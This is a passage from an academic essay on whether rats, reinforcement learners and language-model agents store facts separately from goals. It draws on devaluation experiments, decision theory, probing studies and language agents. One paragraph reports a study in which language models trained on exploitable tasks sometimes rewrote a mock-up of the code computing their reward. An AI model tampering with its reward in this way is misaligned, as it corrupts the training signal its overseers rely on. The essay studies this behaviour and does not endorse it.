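| Model after pellets lose their worth | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, with the new value for pellets | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Merged model, unchanged | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Merged model, with the shared room lowered to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single number for the shared room is right for both turns, so the agent has to explore the maze again. A successor representation built from the same merged rooms would have the same problem, even though it normally adapts at once when rewards change. Amir and colleagues (2025) similarly note that representations optimised for reward may adapt poorly when the reward merely moves.

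How much information an agent loses depends on the range of values its model had to predict. If it also had to predict values for times when only sucrose was worth having, it couldn't merge the two rooms. If it had to give the right answers for every policy and every way of assigning values to states, it would need a full model of the environment. Value-equivalent models therefore illustrate the influence claim, because the agent's values determine which facts it keeps. They don't support the single-state claim, because the agent can still store those facts separately from its current rewards.

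### What devaluation can test

In a two-action devaluation experiment, a rat may like both foods about equally during training. If it kept only the distinctions that mattered to its values then, it could treat the foods as the same outcome, and it would have no way to choose between the actions after one food made it ill. Rats do choose correctly, favoring the action that earned the other food. If the single-state claim means that the rat stores one quantity combining fact and value, this result is evidence against it, at least for those actions and foods.

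The result doesn't count against active inference in general, since a rat with separate tables for facts and preferences would pass the test too. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, accept sensitivity to devaluation and contingency degradation as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. The result also doesn't refute a theory on which goals shape states over a lifetime, because a rat is sometimes tired of one food and not another, and so has good reason to distinguish them even when it likes both.

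Devaluation is even weaker evidence about the influence claim, because it tests knowledge of an outcome the animal was already working for. A rat could pass the test without learning anything about the colour of the walls or anything else that didn't affect its food. Quail that copied another bird's action only if they had been hungry while watching are better evidence, although the quail that weren't hungry may have learned what the action did and had no reason to copy it. Blodgett's rats learned their way around a maze before it contained any food, which counts against a strong version of the claim unless curiosity had made the layout matter to them.

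Experimenters could test the influence claim by letting rats explore a maze with food at one end and water at the other, some while hungry and some while thirsty. They would then swap the rats' needs and record which way the rats turned with the food and water removed. If needs influence which facts rats learn, rats that explored while hungry should be worse at finding the water than rats that explored while thirsty, and the reverse should hold for food. All the rats would first have to eat and drink in both states somewhere else. Otherwise, a newly thirsty rat might know where the water was but not yet have learned the value of water when thirsty.

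## Can beliefs and desires be told apart from behaviour alone?

Someone who turns left at a junction may want food and think it is on the left, or may want to avoid food and think it is on the right. Both explanations predict the same turn, so we can't tell from this choice alone which is correct.

Observing more of a person's choices helps separate their beliefs from their desires. If the same person takes a full plate over an empty one when both are in plain view, they probably aren't avoiding food. But decision theorists and computer scientists have shown that even a complete record of someone's choices can leave their beliefs and desires partly undetermined.

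### The same preferences from different beliefs

In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, agents have preferences between propositions, such as "the bakery is open" and "the bakery is closed". Each proposition has a probability and a desirability. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

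The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which sets of probabilities and desirabilities fit the same preferences, and discussed the result for philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Suppose we set the scale so that the average desirability over everything that might happen is 0. If P(A) is the probability of a proposition A and D(A) is its desirability, we can replace them with

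new P(A) = P(A) × [1 + c × D(A)]

new D(A) = a × D(A) / [1 + c × D(A)]

where a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps 1 + c × D(A) above zero for every proposition. We can call these changes Bolker transformations.

Suppose you think the bakery is equally likely to be open or closed, and you assign a desirability of +1 to open and −1 to closed. If a = 1 and c = 0.5, the numbers change as follows.

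| Proposition | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery is open | 0.5 | +1 | 0.75 | +2/3 |
| The bakery is closed | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The average desirability was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and it is now 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0. The new agent is more confident that the bakery is open, but finds an open bakery less desirable and a closed one more undesirable.

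The two agents also rank all more complicated propositions in the same order. For example, the desirability of "the bakery is open, or it is closed and this coin landed heads" changes from 1/3 to 2/7, but in both cases it is better than average and worse than the bakery being open. The order never changes because the new desirability always increases with the old one.

With c = 0.98, the agent would be 99 per cent sure that the bakery is open, and a closed bakery would have a desirability of −50. An observer who knew only the agent's preferences couldn't distinguish this agent from one who has no idea whether the bakery is open and mildly hopes that it is.

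A Bolker transformation can't turn something better than average into something worse than average, so it can't turn a person who wants food into one who avoids it. It also preserves the relative probabilities of equally desirable propositions. For example, "the bakery is open and the coin lands heads" remains half as likely as "the bakery is open". Preferences therefore constrain beliefs and desires considerably, but they don't determine how confidence trades off against strength of desire.

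The probabilities become unique if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any positive c would then make 1 + c × D(A) negative for a sufficiently bad proposition, and any negative c would do so for a sufficiently good one. Only c = 0 is left, so the probabilities can't change and the desirabilities can change only in scale. An agent with a best or worst possible prospect doesn't meet this condition. Broome adds that having no best or worst prospect isn't enough, and that it is unclear what else an agent's preferences would need.

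We could also collect more evidence. Suppose we offer the agent a choice between a prize if the bakery is open and the same prize if it is closed. If the prize is equally welcome either way, the first agent won't mind which offer they get, while the second will prefer the prize if the bakery is open. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory assumes that agents have preferences between all such gambles, and it gives unique probabilities. But some of the gambles it needs are causally impossible, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Another option is to find out directly which events the agent thinks more likely, though we can't do this just by watching what the agent chooses. Elliott proves in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* that, under certain conditions, such comparisons and preferences together fix a unique probability function.

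### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Jeffrey and Savage both assume that an agent's preferences are consistent, but people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about an agent without knowing how rational it is. They assume the observer knows how the agent's surroundings work and knows its entire policy, so can already predict everything it will do.

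The observer has to split this policy into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's reasoning, including its biases and mistakes. At least three such splits fit the behaviour of someone who always turns left.

| Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the action with the highest reward |
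| −1 | 0 | Choose the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Turn left whatever the rewards are |

Any reward function fits any policy, because we can always define a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. If we wanted to help the agent, then whatever we did, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make our choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

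Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the second and third, silly as they seem, if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program that describes a planner and a reward function can produce the policy in one more step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

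A realistic explanation of a person would probably be longer. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include how much of each price was due to this bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but don't prove it. They also accept that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was the shortest, though this would only help someone who already knew that explanation.

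Even if we could rule out the explanations in the table, reversing both the reward function and the planner in the correct explanation would produce another that fits the behaviour equally well. Under this reversed explanation, the agent wants the opposite of what it actually wants and always does the opposite of what would get it. The reversed explanation is almost as simple as the correct one because it adds only two minus signs.

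For a rat, this twin may not be a real alternative. A state that gives pellets a high score but makes the rat avoid them works as an aversion, and the minus signs only change its name. The third explanation is different, because it implies that nothing in the rat assigns worth to anything. The problem is also real for people who fail to do what they want. A smoker who keeps failing to quit may want to smoke, or may want to stop and be bad at it, and the two cases call for different kinds of help.

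People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. Such assumptions are easier to make about animals than about some other agents. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we can usually guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and use this to infer what it believes. They think we are often unsure about both what a language model wants and what it believes.

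### Recovering a world model when the goals are known

We can learn much more from an agent's behaviour if we know its goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that accepts goals as instructions and achieves them reasonably often. The paper proves that an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities just from how the agent's actions depend on its goals.

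The method is to give the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot can press a lever that delivers a pellet 80 per cent of the time, and we want to recover this figure. We tell the robot to press the lever ten times and achieve either of two goals: raise its left arm first and then get more than 7 pellets, or raise its right arm first and then get 7 or fewer. The chance of more than 7 is about 68 per cent, so a competent robot raises its left arm. We then repeat the instruction with 8 in place of 7. The chance of more than 8 is only about 38 per cent, so the robot raises its right arm. From the switch between 7 and 8, we can infer that the lever works about eight times in ten. If it worked half the time, the robot would switch between 4 and 5.

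Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow for a failure rate δ. An agent with δ = 0.2 achieves every goal at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible agent would. If n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and P is the true transition probability, the error in our estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and n = 101, this is √(0.32/80), or about 0.06. Agents that can handle longer goals therefore reveal more accurate models. If an agent is competent only at goals it must achieve at the next step, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

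Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average.

The theorem recovers how the world works, which may differ from what the agent believes. This works because the agent is competent, which it wouldn't be if its beliefs were badly wrong. To recover the agent's beliefs, we would instead have to assume that it does well by the standards of its own model, which presupposes that it has one.

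The theorem also doesn't show that the agent stores facts separately from goals. The imaginary river animal from earlier had a hundred rules, one for each combination of landmark and need. An observer who knew which landmark met each need could work out the order of the landmarks from those rules, although the animal had no map and couldn't change a goal without changing many rules. Richens and colleagues accept that their result shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

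### How far the result extends

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the exact state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Random behaviour makes the estimates less accurate, and the proof now needs a failure rate below one half, because otherwise the agent could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise and we would learn nothing from its choice.

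The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell whether a press has produced a pellet. This is because the goals are stated in terms of what actually happens rather than what the agent observes. An agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has, but it still needs the right probabilities to choose the better bet. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were stated in terms of observations, an agent could do perfectly well without knowing the underlying world. Animals can learn only from what they can detect, so we can probably infer less about them from this result than it first seems.

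Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent's choices depend only on its current state and goal, and are less than optimal, it will do badly at some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose chance of success depends on that transition alone. The agent may know exactly what one lever does and have no idea what another does. But their procedure checks each estimate against the true probability, so the observer must already know that probability to certify that the agent knows it.

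Even an agent that knows exactly what its actions do may have other beliefs that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. We know that its goal is to help as many patients as possible, and it has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI might have either of two causal models, which agree about all the patients it has seen but disagree about patients taking this drug.

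| Patients | Helped by treatment A | Helped by treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

We can't predict which treatment the AI will choose for the new patients, because nothing it has done so far depends on which model it has. In other cases an observer can rule out some choices, especially if the new situation was common in the data. Richens and colleagues similarly note that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Their method recovers what follows each action, but not every belief about why it follows.

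### Two corners of a triangle

Richens and colleagues draw policy, goals and world model as the corners of a triangle. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third, but only with further assumptions.

| What we know | What we can infer | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goals | Policy | The agent plans well, and one plan is better than the others |
| World model and policy | Goals | We know how the agent plans, and have seen what it does in enough different environments |
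| Policy and goals | World model | The agent is fairly good at achieving many goals that take several steps |

Computer scientists call the inference in the second row inverse reinforcement learning. Even when it works, it doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has the world model and the policy but doesn't know how the agent plans, so the inference fails. Someone watching a rat press a lever has even less information, because they see only part of the rat's policy and don't have its world model.

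### How devaluation gets around the problem

In a devaluation experiment, the experimenter changes how much the rat values the food and sees what happens to its policy, rather than trying to infer both its beliefs and its desires from behaviour alone.

We can do the same with the person at the junction by giving them a reason to find the food disgusting, without telling them anything about where it is. The two explanations, which made the same prediction before, now make different ones. The person should stop turning left if they wanted food and thought it was on the left, but keep turning left if they were avoiding food and thought it was on the right.

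This works only if the illness changes the rat's desire for the pellets and not its beliefs about its actions. The experimenter trained the rat and so knows what it has learned about those actions, and the rat gets no new evidence about them while the lever is away. But illness might in principle disrupt the rat's memory of which action earned the pellets. Testing two actions doesn't rule this out, because a rat that had forgotten what pushing left produced would also have less reason to push left, and would still push right.

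One check is to wait until the food regains its value, as it does some time after a filling meal. If the rats then return to the action that used to earn pellets, in an extinction test and without retraining, they can't have lost the knowledge of what it earns. In the incentive learning experiments, rats that had not tasted sucrose since it made them ill kept pressing the lever for it, so the illness had left their knowledge of the lever intact. A later taste, away from the lever, is unlikely to have made them forget what the lever does. Experimenters can also ask human participants what they think an action earns.

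Devaluation doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, though. Their observer already knows everything the agent would do, including after an illness. A planner that ignores rewards could pass the test by including the rule "after pellets have made you ill, push right". We can reject this explanation because neither the rat nor its ancestors had any opportunity to acquire such a rule. The experimenter relies on knowing the rat's history, which a measure of simplicity doesn't take into account.

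Behaviour also doesn't settle the exact strengths of the rat's beliefs and desires. Suppose the two agents with different beliefs about the bakery both go off bread, so that an open bakery now has a desirability of 0 for each. The first still thinks it 50 per cent likely to be open, and the second 75 per cent. They had the same preferences before they went off bread, and if nothing else changes, they still have the same preferences afterwards. We can tell that a value has changed while the probabilities have stayed the same, but not what the probabilities are.

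Even the boundary between facts and values is unclear. Broome discusses one of Savage's examples, a refreshing swim with friends, which is supposed to be good in itself. But how good the swim seems depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp, and how bad cramp seems depends on whether you think you would drown. Similarly, how much a rat values pellets could depend partly on whether it expects them to make it ill, as Balleine and Dickinson suggested for the rats that stopped working after a single illness. Devaluation can separate what the rat knows about getting pellets from how much it wants them, even if that desire depends partly on what it expects to happen after eating them.

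## Do trained artificial agents hold facts and goals separately?

Experimenters have to infer what a rat has stored, but engineers can inspect the inside of an artificial agent directly. In some agents, facts and goals are separate by design, because engineers wrote one part of the program to predict what will happen and another to score the results. A large language model, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, has no such built-in parts, so if it keeps facts and goals apart, it must have learned to do so.

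### Agents built with two parts

The philosophers List and Pettit hold that an agent needs states that depict how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. *Instrumental Robots* argues that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, probably has all three.

Facts and goals are only partly separate in AlphaGo Zero. It is given the rules of Go and uses them to work out which positions its moves might lead to. But it usually can't search to the end of the game, so it evaluates most positions with a learned estimate of its chance of winning. If we now wanted it to win by as many points as possible, the rules would stay the same, but its estimates wouldn't distinguish a position that wins by one point from one that wins by fifty. It would need more training to pursue the new goal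 well.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment can act for reasons. A model-based learner in the earlier maze turns left because it works out that left leads to pellets and that pellets are good. A model-free learner may also turn left, but nothing it uses at the junction represents pellets. Butterfill's flower-buyer can regard something as a reason, but acting for reasons in Butlin's sense doesn't require this ability.

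Agents trained by reward differ from networks trained on correct answers. Butlin points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that both satisfy Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But a network that learns to label photographs only gets better at labelling each one, whereas a reinforcement learner can exploit the effects of its outputs on what it encounters next. The photograph network therefore fits the claim that training gives internal indicators control over output, although it pursues no outcome.

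### Learned desires and the reward that trains them

Giving an agent a place for desires doesn't determine what it will want. Byrnes describes a model-based reinforcement learner as an agent that acts on its desires and a demon in its head that edits them. The desires attach to things in the agent's learned model of the world. The demon knows only how much reward has arrived and how strongly the agent desires its present situation, and it tries to make the two match.

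Suppose the agent gives a situation a desirability of 10, but the reward is −5. The demon doesn't know what caused the bad result, so it might lower the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. If the agent was thinking about the room and not the food, the agent will come to dislike the room.

The agent's desires can therefore differ from the reward function that trained them. An agent rewarded for finding food might come to want food, or the place where it finds food. It might want the reward signal itself, but only if it knows that the signal exists and has it in mind when a reward arrives. So Byrnes rejects the common assumption that such agents plan to maximise their future reward. Most people likewise want to feel good but also care about other things.

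Some language models have acted as if they wanted reward itself. In a study described in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026), Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks where they could earn reward without doing the task. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. This may show a desire for reward, but the models could also have learned a general tendency to take shortcuts.

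Byrnes's account implies that changing the reward function does not immediately change what the agent wants. If an engineer sets the reward for pellets to 0, the agent still wants pellets and knows that left leads to them, so it turns left. Once it has encountered pellets outside the maze and the demon has lowered their desirability, it can plan to avoid them. Similarly, rats that fell ill after drinking sucrose kept working for it until they had tasted it again.

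This separation is also imperfect. Byrnes's category of desires includes the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow a situation, which depends on facts as well as rewards. The agent also predicts the immediate reward at each step, and if the two disagree, it can revise one to fit the other. An agent that has learned that pellets are no longer valuable may therefore still overvalue the room that contains them until it works out the consequences.

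Byrnes wants people to be able to change an AI's goals more directly. One option is to copy the arrangement Byrnes proposes for salt-deprived rats, in which a simple formula combines many narrow predictions into a desire. Changing the weight on a prediction of eating, for example, would then immediately change what the agent wants, even in plans about the distant future. But Byrnes has no detailed plan for which predictions an artificial agent should make.

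### Reading a language model's map

A language model can represent a desire without having it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) claims that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, or of people mentioned in the text, and use these to predict what comes next. A model continuing a story about a thirsty traveller might represent the traveller's thirst to predict that the traveller will look for a well. To find a goal that belongs to the model, we need to study what guides its actions.

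*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model from 2025, had to move through mazes. Each maze was a square grid of text symbols marking walls, open squares, the agent's position and the goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned briefly and chose to go up, down, left or right. It chose a move on a shortest route 97 per cent of the time in grids seven squares wide, but 79 per cent in grids fifteen squares wide. Rotating a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference.

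The experimenters then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to decode the model's internal activity. The probe received some of the activity from just before the model began to reason, together with the coordinates of one square, and predicted what that square contained. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. It correctly labelled between 83 and 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Even in the largest grids, its best estimate of the agent's or the goal's position was off by less than two steps on average.

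On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, as we would expect if the model were acting sensibly on inaccurate beliefs. But at every grid size, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded map, so the probe was missing information that the model used. The model also has only four possible moves, and often two of them lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would be right on a slightly different map by chance.

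The model's activity before reasoning therefore contains a rough map, which is good evidence of a belief-like state if the model uses it. After reasoning, the accuracy of decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the model's next move became easier to decode.

### Where the goal is and what it is worth

The location of the goal is a fact about the maze, so decoding it with a probe does not by itself show that the model is trying to reach the goal. A model trained to stay as far from the goal square as possible would also need to represent its location, as would a model trained only to describe the grid. The probe could also locate walls, though less accurately, and this does not suggest that the model treats walls as goals.

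Arghal and colleagues could also decode how far the agent was from the goal, with an average error of about three steps. In these mazes, squares nearer the goal are always better to be on, so we can't tell whether the model represents distance or value. Experimenters could separate the two by keeping the maze the same and telling the model that it now loses points at the goal square. If the model represents the square's value as well as its location, some of its activity should change with the instruction while the decoded map stays the same.

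The experiments with keys provide better evidence about what attracts the model. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key before it could reach the goal. Others had a key but no door, so the key was useless. A third set had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them.

| Maze | Runs in which the model took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
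|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key, no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two routes, no key | – | 75.5% |

When there was a key but no door, three-quarters of the model's wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal it was given.

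The model may have had a stray desire for keys, but its instructions also explained what keys were for and stressed that it must pick up the key before opening a door. It might have applied this rule out of place, as if by habit, or failed to detect that there was no door. Experimenters could ask the model whether the maze contains a door, then tell it that picking up a key uses up ten steps. If it represents the maze as having no door and still goes for the key, a mistake about the maze can't be the reason. If it stops going for the key after being told about the extra steps, it is at least sensitive to the consequences of taking the key.

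### Editing the goal from inside

Experimenters can alter an artificial network more precisely than a lesion alters a brain. They can record the network's activity on one task, copy that activity into a run on a different task, and see whether its behaviour changes to suit the first task. Arghal and colleagues did this with pairs of small mazes that had the goal or the agent in different places, so that different moves were correct.

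A language model processes text through a series of layers. Copying the model's activity on one maze into its processing of another never changed its move in 456 attempts when the copying was limited to any one of the three layers tested. Copying into all the layers at once did change the move, at least when the copied activity was for the grid itself or for the last symbol before the model's answer. When both mazes called for the same move, copying never disrupted it in 144 attempts. The information that guides the model's moves therefore seems to be spread over several layers.

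This experiment doesn't show whether the model would keep its knowledge if its goal changed. Moving the goal square changes where the model should go, but its goal is still to reach that square. Copying all the activity for one grid into another run is also nearly the same as showing the model the other grid.

There is evidence that belief-like and desire-like states can each affect a network's output. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, not to win. The network formed a representation of the board that influenced its predictions, so a belief-like state doesn't require a desire to win. For desire-like states, Schulz and Scheuber cite work in which altering a language model's internal activity changed its choices but left its skills intact. However, a model could keep its skills and still lose information about what its actions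 lead to.

A better experiment would make the model pursue the key instead of the goal by changing only its internal activity. If it then took the shortest route to the key, and a probe could still decode the same map, the experimenters would have changed what it pursued without changing its representation of the maze. They should also be able to make the model represent a wall in the wrong place while it still pursues the same square.

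### Devaluation for a language-model agent

Schulz and Scheuber outline a devaluation experiment for language-model agents. They want to compare two explanations of why people with compulsions repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. One is weak goal-directed control, and the other is unusually strong habits.

The agent would first learn from rewards for its responses to cues, without being told the intended behaviour. One copy would get a little training and an identical copy would get much more. The experimenters would then devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change. They would then test the agent without feedback, as in an extinction test with rats.

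They would also ask the agent which response produces which outcome, and disable the internal pathway that links cues directly to responses. The two explanations predict different results on these tests for an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome.

| Question | Weak goal-directed control | Strong habits |
|---|---|---|
| When does the agent keep responding? | After little or much training | Only after much training |
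| Does it know what each response earns? | Not well | Yes |
| Does silencing the pathway make it sensitive to devaluation? | No | Yes |

The agent would need an outcome it can observe, such as a message that it has received a blue token, because reward can change a network's connections without appearing in its input. In the silent version, the experimenters would have to present the token without the response that earns it, for the same reason that they make rats ill away from the lever. Silencing would work only if they could find a separate pathway for habits, and a language model may not have one.

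A language model could also produce the expected result just by continuing a pattern from its training text, which includes descriptions of how people and animals behave in experiments. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the problem with GPT-4, which scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading stories about traumatic events, then less anxious after reading a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a person who read those texts would score, and all three correctly predicted the size and direction of both changes. GPT-4's answers therefore don't show whether it was in anything like an anxious state.

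They propose a similar check for the devaluation experiment. A "told copy" of the agent would read a description of the training history without being trained. If it behaved like the trained agent, the experimenters couldn't tell the effect of training from the effect of reading about it. They would first have to confirm that the copy can use such descriptions, since a small model might ignore them. Silencing is even more informative because the agent reads the same text before and after, so the text can't explain any change in its behaviour.

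The problem of extrapolation seems less serious for an agent that passes a two-action version of the test. Suppose it learns that one arbitrary response earns blue tokens and another earns green ones, and only then reads that blue tokens are worthless. It could not have learned from its original training text which response earned blue tokens. If it immediately switches to the other response, it must have kept what it learned about the responses and combined it with the new value. But it might switch because it predicts that a person would avoid worthless tokens, so the result would be stronger evidence that it holds the fact separately than that it has a desire of its own.

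Schulz and Scheuber propose the experiment, and they describe none like it among the 43 published studies they audited. They looked for studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce similar states in them, so they could have missed a devaluation experiment with a different purpose.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers comes closer to contingency degradation. They trained pairs of identical small language models that took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but in each pair only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. So the relation between action and reward affected what the models learned, although this doesn't show that they represented that relation or could revise the value of an outcome separately.

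### Beliefs and desires in a text file

Engineers can also separate facts from goals in software built around a language model. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores observations, goals and plans as text. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are all language agents. The program gives each agent a written backstory, records what the agent observes, and regularly prompts the language model to plan what the agent should do next.

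One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents of its town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent's stored observations are beliefs and its stored goals are desires, and that most theories of belief and desire support this conclusion. The agent seems to want the party under two families of theories. In the first, wanting a party means being disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if your beliefs were true. In the second, it means having an internal representation of the party that plays the right part in causing your behaviour.

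In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on some theories, language agents don't have beliefs or desires. If a desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, for example, an agent without conscious experience can't have one. They say only that language agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs".

Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory of desire, which *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* considers in relation to AI, is harder to apply to the Smallville agent. A successful party doesn't strengthen any connection in the agent's language model, so the line in its backstory doesn't make the party a reward in the theory's sense.

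Facts and goals can change independently in the stored text. A programmer could delete the line about the party without changing any observation, or correct an observation without changing the goal. But the language model that turns this text into plans also has its own tendencies, such as GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to keys, and editing the text would not remove them.

Butlin agrees that the Smallville agents count as agents and that they represent their goals more explicitly than most animals or reinforcement learners do. But the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explain that Butlin denies that representing a goal is enough for desire. In Quinn's example, a man has a state that combines with his beliefs to make him turn on every radio, yet he sees nothing good in having the radios on.

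Butlin adds two conditions. The agent must use the goal in practical reasoning, which means that the way it chooses actions has the function of finding ones that achieve its goals. It must also acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together, as people do when frustration leads them to give up one of two conflicting aims. Butlin thinks the Smallville agents fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals and the agents reflect on their memories, not their goals. However, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the agents also draw general conclusions about their own values, so their goals may not be entirely fixed.

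Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a different way to exclude compulsions: an agent is genuinely attracted to an action only if it reasons its way to the action from its basic goals. But the radio man could reason carefully about how to reach a distant radio, and turning it on would still seem pointless to him. To exclude his case, we have to ask about the basic goal itself, as Butlin does.

Butlin's second condition may be too strict, though. A newborn baby seems to want milk before it could have revised any of its desires. The condition also makes desire depend on history, so two agents with identical programs could differ in whether they want anything, just as two identical fish could differ in whether they have a belief on Dretske's theory. A weaker requirement would be that the agent's goals can now affect one another, whatever their origin. We could test a Smallville agent for this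 by giving it a second goal that conflicts with the party, such as saving money, and checking whether it revises either one.

Whether a language model meets Butlin's first condition depends on what it has learned to do. Its original training rewarded it for predicting text, but it may have learned practical reasoning as a way to predict what people with goals will do. Some models also receive further training by reward, which could give them this function more directly. To test whether a model reasons towards a goal or only imitates people who have that goal, we could choose goals that require unusual steps. For example, if the only way to get guests to a party were to cancel the invitations, an agent that only imitated party planners would probably keep sending them.
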